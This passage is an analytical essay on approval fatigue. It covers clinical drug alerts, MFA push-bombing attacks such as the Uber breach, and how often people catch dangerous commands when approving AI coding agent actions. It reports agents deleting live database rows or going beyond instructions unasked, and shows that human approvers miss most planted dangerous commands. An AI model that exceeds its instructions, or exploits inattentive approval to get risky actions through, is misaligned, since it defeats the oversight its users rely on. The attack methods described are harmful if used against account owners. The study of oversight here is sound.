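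The study used the records of 112 primary care clinicians (93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners) from January 2010 to June 2013. All worked for a network of clinics in and around New York City that serves patients with limited access to care. Their software produced 326,203 drug alerts, which covered allergies and interactions between drugs, and 1,266,325 reminders. Reminders recommended care such as a flu vaccine or a cancer screening, and usually appeared when the clinician opened a patient's record. The median clinician received about 4,200 reminders and nearly 1,000 drug alerts a year.

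Almost all of the study's firm results concern the reminders, which resemble approval requests less than the drug alerts do. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, and the median acceptance rate was 0.0%, so acceptance could hardly fall further however many alerts a clinician received.

For reminders, Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians with one another while allowing for the other factors they had measured.

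| Difference between clinicians | Difference in the rate of accepting reminders |
|---|---|
| One more reminder per visit | 30% lower |
| Share of repeats higher by five percentage points | 10% lower |
| One more drug alert per visit | 91% higher |
| 100 more visits a year | 1% higher, not significant |

A repeat was a reminder that the same clinician had already received about the same patient in the same year. Repeats made up 26% of the median clinician's reminders and 32% of the drug alerts. For the middle half of clinicians, between 16.5% and 35.1% of reminders were repeats. Moving from the low end of that range to the high end is associated with an acceptance rate about a third lower.

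Ancker and colleagues concluded that the evidence favoured overload from complex work and uninformative alerts, rather than from the sheer amount of work. But their data also roughly fit another explanation, that clinicians may have had time to act on only about the same number of reminders at each visit, however many appeared. At the median of 3.2 reminders per visit and an acceptance rate of 19.4%, a clinician accepts 0.62 reminders per visit. With one more reminder and a rate 30% lower, the clinician accepts 0.57. If time was the limit, the share accepted would fall as reminders increased, even if clinicians read every one with care.

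Cause and effect may also run the other way, with ignored reminders leading to more repeats and more reminders per visit. A vaccine reminder, for example, will probably reappear at the patient's next visit unless the clinician orders the vaccine. The result for drug alerts also fits poorly with the overload explanation, because clinicians who received more of these alerts accepted more reminders. The researchers suspected that this was due to patients taking many drugs. An unmeasured difference between patients can easily produce such an association.

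### The test of decline over time

The test of desensitisation used much less data. Ancker and colleagues looked for reminders that were new during the study, stayed in use for at least six months, and reached at least ten clinicians five or more times each. Only six reminders qualified, and the analysis covered 46 clinicians. The researchers tracked each reminder's acceptance rate monthly from its launch.

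One of the six, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65, showed the predicted early peak and decline. The researchers thought it fell because more patients had been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. Two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly declined, and the remaining three showed no clear trend.

This is evidence against a steep decline over months, but it cannot rule out habituation. The same software already showed the clinicians more than 90 kinds of reminder each year, so they may have stopped attending to the format long before a new message arrived. In the scanner studies, attention fell from the second showing of a warning, and monthly averages would hide a drop that fast. None of the six was a drug alert. Ancker and colleagues also cite a contrary result from another hospital system, where doctors at first responded to about 50% of alerts inviting them to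 recruit patients for a clinical trial, but to only about 35% after 36 weeks.

The study's two findings about repetition concern different situations. When a reminder reappears for the same patient, the clinician has often already answered the question. If clinicians had overridden the first reminder, they overrode later ones 88% of the time, compared with 52% if they had accepted it. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58%. When a familiar reminder appears for a new patient, the question is new, and the researchers found no general decline in these cases.

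Summaries often merge the study's two results on repeated alerts. A summary on PSNet, a patient-safety website run by a US government agency, reports that overrides were unrelated to "repeated exposure to the same alert". That describes the test over time, but it leaves out that the share of repeats was among the strongest predictors in the study. *Project Hermes* (2026), which proposes a way to check health predictions made from wearable devices, makes the opposite mistake. It cites the study as evidence that desensitisation to repeated notifications is well documented, although the study tested for desensitisation and did not find it.

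### What the overrides at Brigham and Women's Hospital show

Ancker and colleagues studied more than a million alerts but could not judge which ones deserved acceptance. Nanji, Seger and Slight (2018) made that judgment in *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, using three years of alerts from Brigham and Women's Hospital, a 793-bed teaching hospital in Boston. Staff overrode 73.3% of alerts about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs. Reviewers judged about 60% of overrides appropriate and 40% inappropriate, but that split varied greatly between kinds of alert.

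| Kind of alert | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Patient already has the same or a similar drug | 98% |
| Allergy | 96.5% |
| Hospital prefers a different drug | 82.5% |
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's age | 26.4% |
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's kidneys | 2.2% |

An override rate of 73.3% would be hard to interpret without the second set of figures, because a careful doctor would also dismiss a pointless warning about a duplicate drug. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026), a review of research on nurses and hospital software, says that overriding is "not a direct synonym for fatigue".

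Even the share of inappropriate overrides does not give the catch rate. Suppose that staff overrode 73.3% of 1,000 alerts and that 40% of those overrides were inappropriate. They would have overridden 733 alerts, 293 of them wrongly, and accepted 267. If all the accepted alerts were justified, staff heeded 267 of 560 justified alerts, or 48%. If staff accepted alerts at random, only 40% of the accepted alerts were justified, and staff heeded 27% of the justified ones. The published figures fit either case, because reviewers examined the overrides and not the acceptances. If the two percentages can be combined, staff overrode at least half of the justified alerts. This is only a rough guide, because the 73.3% covers three kinds of alert and the 40% covers more.

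How reviewers judge an override appropriate also needs some scrutiny. In six of the same hospital's intensive care units, staff overrode 88.5% of 24,231 alerts between July 2016 and April 2017. Two pharmacists then independently reviewed 2,448 of the overrides, using criteria written in advance for each kind of alert. Depending on the alert, an override could count as appropriate if the patient had taken the drug before without a reaction, or was receiving it for comfort at the end of life. The pharmacists agreed in 92% of cases, settled the rest by discussion, and judged 82% of the overrides appropriate.

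Such close agreement shows that the reviewers applied the criteria consistently, but the criteria could still be wrong. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reviewed 23 studies and found that reviewers within each study usually agreed well, yet the share of overrides they judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. Override rates ranged from 46% to 96%. Hospitals have different alerts and patients, and researchers use different criteria, so comparing two hospitals' figures is a poor way to tell which has the more attentive doctors. A correct override also doesn't prove that the doctor read the warning. At Brigham, a doctor who dismissed every duplicate-drug alert without reading it would have been right 98% of the time.

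The intensive care records count against one version of the fatigue account, in which staff who see many alerts end up dismissing all of them. The same units overrode 97% of kidney alerts but only 2% of alerts that a drug was contraindicated for an older patient. Many of the kidney alerts concerned minerals such as potassium and had little clinical importance. Even after thousands of poor alerts, these doctors still responded to a kind of alert that was usually right.

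### Sicker patients, refills and faulty alerts

Studies disagree about whether clinicians who receive more alerts also override a larger share of them. Ancker and colleagues cite an influential review and a later study that both found no such relationship. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* did find one. The 544 prescribers who received 20 or fewer of these kidney alerts overrode an average of 70% of them, while the 40 who received more overrode 90.5%. Reviewers judged only 29.4% of a sample of 289 overrides appropriate, so low-quality alerts cannot fully explain the overrides. This is about the closest that the hospital records come to the pattern expected from approval fatigue.

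Yet the same pattern could arise without fatigue. Patients with failing kidneys need more drugs and set off more alerts, and their doctors may have decided to accept some risk because the alternatives are worse. A doctor who disagrees with an alert's threshold will also get and override the same alert each time the prescription is renewed. If the volume of alerts had made the frequent overriders careless, we would expect their overrides to be much less appropriate than other people's, but reviewers found only a slight difference.

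*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) examined alerts that warned doctors when a patient's genes might make a common painkiller riskier. It found that each additional alert made an override more likely. This is hard to attribute to fatigue alone, because the alerts also appeared for refills, when the doctor often knew that the patient had tolerated the drug. Doctors were more likely to accept the alert after a longer gap between prescriptions, with the clearest change at 409 days. Either recovery from habituation or reasonable doubt about whether an old prescription was still safe could explain this.

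The reasons clinicians give for overriding an alert don't show whether they considered it carefully. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, which appeared 1,243 times. Clinicians overrode it 742 times, and in 650 of those cases they chose one of three reasons from a list: they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Most of these overrides were deliberate decisions if the clinicians did what they said, but rubber-stamping if they only clicked the nearest option to dismiss the alert. An auditor would have to check how many of the promised measurements took place to tell which it was.

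Many alerts are also faulty, and a few badly designed ones can give a hospital a high override rate. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes a health system that recorded 51 million alert events in six months, 3.7 million of which interrupted someone's work. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of the overrides. One prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment based on an old diagnosis, such as depression, rather than the patient's reason for coming to hospital. Another appeared if a doctor began checking a new patient's medicines before the pharmacist had finished.

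Faulty and needless alerts persist partly because the people who choose them do not have to answer them, the same problem Herley described as an overgrazed common. In interviews for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026), people involved in governing a hospital's alerts reported that safety leaders worried more about a missing alert than about too many. Other interviewees complained that managers used alerts to compensate for problems with staffing or procedure. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019) adds that software developers have been reluctant to remove alerts for fear of a lawsuit if a patient is harmed.

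Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) typically said they developed fatigue towards particular types of alert rather than all of them. One expected a new font or format to help only until people got used to it. In *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025), 81% of the doctors surveyed felt overwhelmed by the number of alerts and 55% admitted dismissing some without reading them, though 76% still found the alerts helpful.

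The hospital in that survey then removed two types of non-critical alert, about 13,000 a month, and prescribing did not change significantly. This suggests that the removed alerts had no effect, which is a good reason to remove them. There was no sign that doctors paid more attention to the remaining alerts, but prescription counts might not reveal such a change, and there was no comparison group.

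In May 2015 Brigham replaced its own ordering system with a commercial one. The number of alerts rose about fivefold, and staff overrode some kinds significantly more often. But the new system lacked the years of local adjustments that had limited poor alerts, and it showed warnings when a doctor signed an order instead of when the doctor wrote it. Volume, quality and timing all changed at once, so we cannot say which of them drove the increase in overrides.

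### A randomised trial in India

Random assignment removes most of these difficulties. *Reducing Prescription Errors Through Information Intervention* (Shao, Choudhary and Majumdar, 2026) analysed an experiment by HealthPlix, an Indian company that makes software for writing prescriptions. The company chose 1,701 doctors who ran their clinics alone and randomly assigned 473 of them to receive warnings about major drug interactions. One of the interacting ingredients turned red, a warning sign appeared beside the other, and a line at the bottom of the screen named both. The doctor could continue without responding to the warning.

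The warnings ran for a month from 30 June 2022. Doctors who received them prescribed 8.6% fewer interacting pairs than they would have otherwise, judging by the change in the comparison group. Before the trial, they prescribed an average of 2.16 such pairs a day.

| Week of the trial | Reduction in interacting pairs per doctor per day |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.20 |
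| 5 | 0.18 |

Repeated warnings about real patients kept their effect, at least for a time. The reduction did not shrink, though it should have if doctors had quickly learned to ignore the warnings. Shao and colleagues also found no significant difference between busy and less busy doctors.

Doctors could still have become somewhat habituated to the warnings even though the total held steady. At first the improvement came mainly from doctors who removed a drug after seeing the warning. Later, doctors increasingly avoided prescribing the dangerous pair in the first place. That avoidance could have offset a weaker response to the warnings that still appeared, leaving the total unchanged. Testing for this would require tracking, week by week, how often doctors changed a prescription after a warning.

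The conditions were also favourable. The software flagged only major interactions, so a doctor saw perhaps two warnings on an average day, far fewer than the clinicians in New York. The trial lasted only five weeks. Because the comparison group received no warnings, the trial cannot show whether doctors would have done better or worse with alerts that required a response. More than nine in ten interactions remained, although some of those prescriptions may have been justified.

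### Investigated harm

Regulators and journalists have attributed a number of deaths to ignored alarms. Drew and colleagues describe a 2010 case in which a patient at an American hospital had a cardiac arrest after the monitor had sounded several alarms for a low heart rate. Nobody on duty in the unit remembered hearing them. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the federal agency that investigated, took this as a sign of alarm fatigue and concluded that fatigue had contributed to the death. That inference is plausible, but noise or distance from the monitor could also explain why the nurses didn't remember the alarms.

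A 2011 Boston Globe investigation identified more than 200 deaths over five years in which staff had not responded properly to monitor alarms. PSNet cites that investigation along with a prescribing error in which a teenager received 38 times the intended dose of an antibiotic. The ordering doctor had seen a warning, but colleagues had advised the doctor to "just ignore the alerts". So an overseer who hasn't been worn down by warnings can still learn from colleagues to dismiss them.

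Investigations like these start with a patient who was harmed and work backwards. They show that dismissing warnings can contribute to harm, but they leave out the far larger number of dismissals that did no harm, so they cannot show how much the volume of alarms raises the risk. In the Brigham intensive care records, reviewers found 16.5 actual or possible drug injuries per 100 alerts after overrides that pharmacists judged inappropriate, compared with 2.7 after appropriate ones. The reviewers did not know the pharmacists' judgments, which makes the comparison more credible.

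The reviewers, however, considered only four of the 56 injuries to be definitely due to the drug. In the most serious case, a clinician overrode an alert about the sedating antidepressant trazodone for a patient whose heart tracing was already abnormal on admission. The patient then had a cardiac arrest and died a few days later. The patient was also taking two other drugs, and the reviewers judged the override only possibly to blame.

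## Attacks that exploit login approval requests

It is much easier to judge whether someone was right to approve a login request than whether a doctor was right to override an alert, which can take two pharmacists and a patient's chart. Many employers and universities use push-based multi-factor authentication (MFA). Once someone enters the correct password, the system sends a request to the account owner's phone, and the login goes ahead only if the owner taps "approve". Owners should approve the request if they have just tried to log in and refuse it otherwise, because an unexpected request usually means that someone else has the password.

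CISA's *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), a fact sheet from the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes an attack that the agency calls "MFA fatigue" or "push bombing". Someone with a stolen password repeatedly tries to log in, which fills the owner's phone with approval requests. The owner may then approve one by accident, out of annoyance, or in the belief that it is genuine. MFA fatigue therefore involves more than inattention, since a person who gives in to stop the interruptions may have read every request.

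### The Uber breach

The best-known case is the breach of the ride-hailing company Uber in September 2022. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), the attacker probably bought a contractor's password on the dark web after malware had infected the contractor's personal device. The attacker then tried repeatedly to log in. Each attempt sent the contractor a login approval request, and the contractor eventually accepted one. The attacker went on to get into several other employees' accounts and gained wider access to internal tools. Uber found that the attacker had downloaded some internal messages and had taken or viewed data from a tool for managing invoices. It found no sign that the attacker had reached the systems behind its public apps.

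On this account, repeated requests wore the contractor down, but the hacker described a more complicated attack. Motherboard's *The Uber Hack Shows Push Notification 2FA Has a Downside* reported on a screenshot of the hacker's conversation with a security expert. In it, the hacker claimed to have contacted the contractor on WhatsApp, posing as an Uber IT worker, and said the contractor needed to grant access. The contractor gave in after about an hour.

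If that is true, the contractor had a reason to approve, though a false one. The stream of requests may have made the message more believable, because a real IT department might well contact someone about such a fault. We cannot tell from this one case whether either the requests or the message would have worked alone.

### How many requests came before an approval

A much larger set of cases comes from Duo, a login-approval service owned by Cisco. Cisco Talos, the company's security research group, published figures on 15,000 catalogued push attacks from June 2023 to May 2024. Users accepted 5% of them. Most of those who accepted had received between one and five requests, and very few had received 20 to 50.

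Bombardment therefore explains few of these acceptances. But the published request counts don't show whether it is effective, because they cover only users who accepted. Suppose that 14,900 short attacks succeeded 5% of the time and 100 long ones succeeded 30% of the time. The short attacks would produce 745 acceptances and the long ones 30. Only about 4% of acceptances would follow a bombardment, even though a bombarded user was six times as likely to accept. Attackers also have no reason to continue once a user accepts, so an attack that might have run to 40 requests counts as short if the user accepts the second.

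Long attacks could succeed often even if they did not wear people down. Weinert (2022), then Microsoft's director of identity security, reported in *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. If the chance stayed at 1% for every later request, an attacker would succeed 4.9% of the time with five requests, 18% with 20 and 39% with 50. The user would be as careful at the fiftieth request as at the first, but would have had 50 chances to make a mistake. Evidence of fatigue would be a rise in the chance of approval from one request to the next, like the one Turan assumed in simulating a tiring reviewer. Such a rise could be hard to see in attack records, because the people most likely to approve do so early and drop out of the later counts.

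The 5% is also a weaker measure of users' care than it seems. A Duo request expires after 60 seconds and then counts as refused, which protects users who are away from their phones. Attacks failed most often because nobody responded. Some of those users may have recognised the attack and ignored it, while others may never have seen the request. If only half of the users saw a request in time, the acceptance rate among them was about 10%.

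A 5% success rate is still dangerous for an organisation, because one approval can be enough to let an attacker in. If an attacker had the passwords of 14 employees, and each employee had an independent 5% chance of accepting a fraudulent request, the chance that at least one would accept would be 51%. In the first quarter of 2024, the underlying cause of 25% of the security incidents that Talos handled was that users accepted fraudulent requests. That share is higher than 5% because an incident team mostly sees attacks that succeeded.

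Later reports show that the attacks continued. Cisco Talos (2025) ranked them second among types of attack on MFA in its review of 2024, behind attempts to guess passwords across many accounts. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, as DomainTools summarises it, found prompt bombing in 14% of incidents that involved manipulating people. Neither result measures how often users approve the requests.

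### Habits from genuine requests

If attackers get few of their approvals by bombarding people with requests, people may instead be approving out of a habit they formed answering genuine requests. That would still be approval fatigue, but the employer's login system would have caused it before the attacker sent anything.

*DuoLungo* (Prapty and Tsudik, 2026) shows how routine these approvals can be. It analyzes nine months of logs from a computer cluster at the University of California, Irvine. Most of the 57 users who answered a survey said they used Duo once or twice a day, which comes to several hundred requests a year. The median approval came 6.9 seconds after the password, including the time to deliver the request and find the phone. Users entered a correct password 43,939 times and explicitly refused a request 42 times, or less than once in 1,000 logins.

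People could easily form a habit of approving requests under these conditions, but the figures don't show that they did. Someone who has just typed a password knows why the phone is buzzing, so a quick approval is usually correct. Prapty and Tsudik did not test how the same users responded to requests they had not caused.

The timing of the Duo attacks is equally ambiguous. In the United States they peaked between 8 and 9 a.m., when many people log in for the day. Talos infers that attackers send a few requests at a time when they will seem normal, then move on to the next person. The peak shows when attackers sent requests, not when users were most likely to accept them. Users who accepted in the morning may have tapped out of habit or mistaken the attacker's request for their own. At Irvine, approvals were slowest on average between 5 and 9 a.m., so there is no sign of a morning rush there.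 However, people may have had their phones further away at those hours.

Research on login notices, which report a login without asking for approval, indirectly supports the habit explanation. In *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications* (2022), more than 90% of participants did not want a notice for every login, and 15% explicitly mentioned fatigue. The researchers think that people who receive needless notices learn to regard all notices as unimportant. But these figures reflect stated preferences, and someone who dislikes frequent notices may still read them.

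The published Duo figures are not enough to test the habit explanation, because they do not relate acceptance to the number of genuine requests each user normally received. If habit were responsible, people who approve ten genuine requests a day should accept more fraudulent ones than people who approve one a week. Even that comparison would be imperfect, since the two groups probably do different jobs. Randomly varying how often people have to approve their own logins would give a clearer answer.

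### Requests that look like the user's own

*Bypassing Push-based Second Factor and Passwordless Authentication with Human-Indistinguishable Notifications* (Jubur, Shrestha and colleagues, 2021) tested in a laboratory how people respond when an attacker's login requests arrive alongside their own. Twenty people each logged in 32 times to an account created for the study. In half of the sessions, the phone showed only the participant's own request. In the other half, it also showed two requests from a simulated attacker, placed above the participant's own. The attacker's requests had the same location and network address as the participant's in half of these attack sessions, and a different location and network address in the rest.

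The researchers explained what the requests were for, advised participants to check the details, and told them they could refuse or ignore anything that looked wrong. An attack succeeded if the participant approved either of the attacker's requests. Overall, 83% of attacks succeeded.

| Attacker's request | Attacks that succeeded | Genuine logins approved | Likelihood ratio of an approval |
|---|---|---|---|
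| Same details as the participant's | 98.7% | 98.4% | 1.00 |
| Different details | 68.2% | 98.4% | 0.69 |

When the details were the same, even a careful reader could not have told the requests apart. The only clue was that there were three of them. Nearly all participants noticed the extra requests at some point, but only about a fifth attributed them to malicious activity, and more than a third thought the login system had produced them.

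Jubur and colleagues found signs that participants were paying attention. When the phone let people answer without opening a request, they still opened it and saw the login details about 40% of the time. They also took longer to answer in attack sessions, averaging 14.0 seconds compared with 10.7 in ordinary ones. The researchers therefore blamed the design of the request, which didn't tie it to a particular login. Prompts from AI agents have a similar flaw when they show a command but not its consequences.

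That explanation fits the identical requests better than those whose details differed. When the details differed, the phone showed evidence of an attack, yet more than two-thirds of the attacks succeeded. Nine of the 20 participants fell for every attack of this kind and four fell for none, so some people could evidently use the information. The others may not have looked at it, or may not have understood it, since few people know their own network address.

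Jubur and colleagues also calculated that an attack with different details would succeed 90% of the time if tried twice and 97% if tried three times. They assumed that each attempt had an independent 68% chance of success. But four participants resisted all eight such attacks, which suggests that the attempts were not independent. If one person in five keeps resisting, repetition cannot raise the success rate much above 80%.

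The experiment does not measure fatigue. The researchers put the sessions in random order and reported averages for the whole test, which don't show whether people became less careful as it went on. The 83% is also not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed, because the participants had no real account to lose and every simulated attack coincided with a login of their own. In the Duo records, many requests probably reached people who were not logging in at that moment, which may partly explain why only 5% of attacks succeeded.

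### Copying a number

Number matching ties an approval to one login. The login screen displays a two-digit number, and the user has to type it into the app on their phone. If an attacker started the login, the number is on the attacker's screen, where the user can't see it.

A reflexive tap then no longer lets an attacker in. A user who typed two digits at random would get them right about once in 100 tries. The method should also stop most attacks of the kind Jubur and colleagues tested. A user logging in at the same time as the attacker might type the number from their own screen into the attacker's request, but the two numbers would almost always differ, so the attacker's login would fail. CISA adds that sending many requests becomes pointless because each has its own number.

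Number matching does not protect people who have been persuaded to help. Weinert points out that an attacker could still send the user the number through a separate channel. The Uber attacker, by their own account, already had such a channel in WhatsApp. Number matching would have stopped a contractor who tapped "approve" out of annoyance, but perhaps not one who believed that the IT department needed the login. A fake login page that passes information between the user and the real site could also show the user the right number. CISA therefore recommends number matching as an interim measure for organisations that cannot yet adopt login methods that resist fake sites.

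### Comparing a code

A related method, compare-and-confirm, displays the same code on the login screen and in the phone request. The user checks that the codes match and taps "approve", without typing anything. *Usability and Security Analysis of the Compare-and-Confirm Method* (Jubur, Saxena and Reegu, 2025) reports a test of the method with 65 people. Each person logged in 24 times, and in half of those logins the codes did not match.

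Participants approved 97.1% of the genuine requests and 49.6% of the mismatched ones. They did better than people who were guessing, who would also have refused about half of the genuine requests, although Jubur and colleagues describe the detection rate for mismatched requests as close to chance. An approval roughly halves the odds that a request is fraudulent (likelihood ratio 0.51). One simple explanation is that participants compared the codes about half of the time and otherwise approved without checking.

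Other results fit that explanation. Participants took 8.08 seconds on average to answer both genuine and mismatched requests, so they do not seem to have paused over the mismatched ones. Six-character codes worked no better than four-character ones. The results of the attacks also did not differ significantly between people who logged in on a computer and those who logged in on the phone itself, who had to switch between apps to compare the codes. Yet 41.5% said afterwards that they always checked the code, and another 30.8% said they often did.

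Jubur and colleagues suggest that compare-and-confirm improves on ordinary push requests, because participants in the 2021 study detected only about 31% of attacks with different details. The two experiments are hard to compare, however, because each attack session in the 2021 study included two requests from the attacker alongside the participant's own request. Participants in the later experiment saw a single request with the wrong code.

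Performance outside the laboratory could be worse. Half of the requests in this study were fraudulent, but most people rarely receive a fraudulent one, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. On the other hand, participants had nothing of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than usual.

With compare-and-confirm, a user who doesn't check can approve a fraudulent login with one tap. Number matching usually blocks the login in that case, because the user has to supply information that only the person at the login screen can see. Jubur and colleagues therefore recommend making users enter or select the code. Some of their participants suggested the same, although others liked not having to type anything.

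### Results from deployment

Microsoft has reported the most favourable result from real use. Weinert wrote in 2022 that number matching, together with details of the app and location behind each login, "eliminated MFA fatigue attacks when enabled" in studies with live customers. Nearly 10,000 organisations were using number matching every day at the time. The studies tested the two changes together, and Weinert did not report how many attacks the studies covered or how long the studies ran. The claim is plausible for attacks that rely on an unthinking tap, because with number matching a tap alone no longer approves the login.

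After 8 May 2023, Microsoft began extending number matching to everyone who approves logins through its Authenticator app, OnMSFT reported. The change makes approving logins somewhat less convenient. Microsoft notes that people can no longer approve these requests from a watch and have to use their phones.

Attackers can also avoid sending the victim a request at all. One way is to register their own device to approve the victim's logins, for example by deceiving an IT department. Cisco Talos' *You have to invite them in* reports that fraudulent device registrations rose by 178% in 2025. Attackers may have turned to this method because login requests became harder to exploit, but the increase alone does not establish that.

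Organisations can also act on requests that users do not approve. Weinert recommends automatically changing the password of any account with a risky login attempt that fails at the approval step, which stops the requests. CISA advises organisations to investigate every refusal, since it may mean someone has stolen the password. At Irvine that would have meant about one investigation a week. Investigating every request that timed out would have meant about 40 a week, and many of those requests were probably innocent. Of the 25 people surveyed who had failed to log in because of Duo, 16 said they did not have their phone with them.

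## Measurements of people approving the actions of AI agents

A login request concerns a single event, and the account owner usually knows whether they caused it. A coding agent, by contrast, asks the user to approve actions it chose itself, sometimes hundreds of times in one session, and the user may never have seen the command before. Researchers have surveyed people about how they answer these requests, and one large experiment tested who would refuse a planted dangerous command.

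*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes the cycle that produces approval requests. The user opens the agent in a project folder and gives it a task. A program called the harness passes the task to a language model, which replies with a proposed action, such as reading a file or running a command. The harness checks the proposal against its rules and allows it, blocks it, or pauses to ask the user. It then returns the result to the model, which proposes the next action.

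Three of the six products that the paper compares ask the user by default before changing a file inside the project. Most of the six match the text of a command against lists of patterns, so a small change in wording can determine whether the user sees a prompt. The prompt may also offer more than a yes or no. In one example, a user asked OpenAI's agent Codex to replace a word in a file. Codex proposed a one-line script that checked whether the file existed, edited it with the command `sed -i`, and searched it for the new word. The user could approve the script and choose not to be asked about `sed -i` again, although that command can edit other files too.

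### Approval rates in Claude Code

In its first report on the subject, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic said that users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 it reported 97%, so the refusal rate had fallen by more than half. Anthropic takes the later figure as a sign that many users approve prompts reflexively.

The approval rate leaves out many of the people who find the prompts most annoying, because they can stop the prompts from appearing. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule that let shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Rules that remove routine prompts should leave a riskier mix of requests, which should lower the approval rate, so the rise in that rate probably has another cause. Agents may have proposed fewer bad actions, users may have become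 less careful, or Anthropic may have counted differently. Anthropic gives no sample size or period for either figure.

Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. Some users who stop answering prompts still supervise the agent by interrupting it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) cites records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often than others, but also interrupted the agent more often.

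### A dangerous command in 1,053 sessions

To measure the catch rate, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own code. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

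The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% (95% interval 11.6% to 15.8%). Anthropic's automated reviewer, an AI model that judges actions before they run, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the reviewer each caught a command that the other let through. The remaining numbers can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it | Total |
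|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 15% of the commands that the automated reviewer blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The commands that the reviewer missed were apparently harder for people to catch too, so these testers would have added little as a second check. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943.

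### How much an approval revealed

The likelihood ratio depends on how often the testers refused safe commands, which Anthropic does not report. As a rough substitute, the table uses the rate at which Claude Code's users refuse prompts, 3%, for the whole experiment and for the two parts of a session that Anthropic describes. That rate comes from different people doing different work, and it includes any dangerous prompts they refused. The last column assumes that 1% of commands are dangerous, so the odds that a command is dangerous are 1 to 99 before anyone answers.

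| When the dangerous command appeared | Testers who refused it | Likelihood ratio of an approval | Odds of danger after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | About 17% | 0.86 | 1 to 116 |
| All sessions | 13.6% | 0.89 | 1 to 111 |
| After 50 or more prompts | About 5% | 0.98 | 1 to 101 |

The careful reviewer in the first example of a thousand requests had a ratio of 0.10, and the odds after approval were about 1 to 970. By comparison, an approval from these testers was weak evidence of safety even early in a session, and almost no evidence late in one.

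The borrowed false refusal rate of 3% makes little difference to this result. If the testers never refused a safe command, the overall ratio would be 0.86. However, if they refused 5% of safe commands late in a session, an approval at that stage would give no information about whether a command was safe.

A refusal was more informative. On the same assumption, testers were 4.5 times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a safe one, so a refusal would raise the odds that a command was dangerous from 1:99 to about 1:22. After 50 prompts, this ratio fell from 4.5 to 1.7.

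### How many misses repetition can explain

The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with fatigue. The automated reviewer's block rate stayed flat as sessions went on, which suggests that the later commands were no harder to recognise. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a study that directly observed a similar decline in four software engineers, who became less engaged as a task went on and overlooked details of what their AI assistant had produced.

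Still, Anthropic does not say that it randomly assigned how many prompts testers answered before the dangerous command. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. People who approve everything immediately will get through more prompts than people who read them, so they may be more likely to have answered 50 before the dangerous one appears. If so, part of the decline would reflect differences between the testers rather than the effect of repeated prompts. Anthropic also does not report how many testers were in each group. If only 40 people had answered more than 50 prompts, the 95% interval around 5% would run from about 1% to 17%.

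Even if repetition caused the whole decline, it would account for few of the misses. If testers had kept refusing at the early rate of 17%, they would have stopped 179 commands instead of 143. The additional 36 are about 4% of the 910 they approved. Something other than repetition within the session must explain the rest.

Some of the testers may have developed approval fatigue before the experiment began, since they were professionals who may have answered thousands of similar prompts at work. If so, approval fatigue would be responsible for a much larger share of the misses. Comparing people new to coding agents with regular users would test this, but Anthropic does not report such a comparison.

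The testers also had little reason to refuse. None of their own files were at risk, and they could reasonably assume that whoever had built the test environment could restore it. They thought the study was about coding, so refusing a command might have seemed to get in the way of the task. By contrast, the students in the app-store experiment knew what to refuse and had their own phones and course credit at stake, and they began by refusing 87% of risky apps.

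For these reasons, 13.6% is probably too low an estimate for people working on projects they care about. It could be too high for commands that an attacker has disguised, since the planted commands were clearly dangerous.

Anthropic also examined sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent had done something as serious as deleting rows from a live database without an explicit request from the user. The share was 2.4% in flagged sessions with the automated reviewer. These users had something to lose, but they chose which mode to use, perhaps for different kinds of task, and the safety systems may not flag both kinds of session equally well. The comparison also cannot show what share of harmful actions users caught, because it does not count the ones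 they refused.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the automated alternative and published the experiment in the announcement that made that alternative the default. But it has also published less flattering results. In the first report, Anthropic found that the automated reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. It called switching to the automated reviewer "arguably a regression" for anyone who approves every action carefully, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

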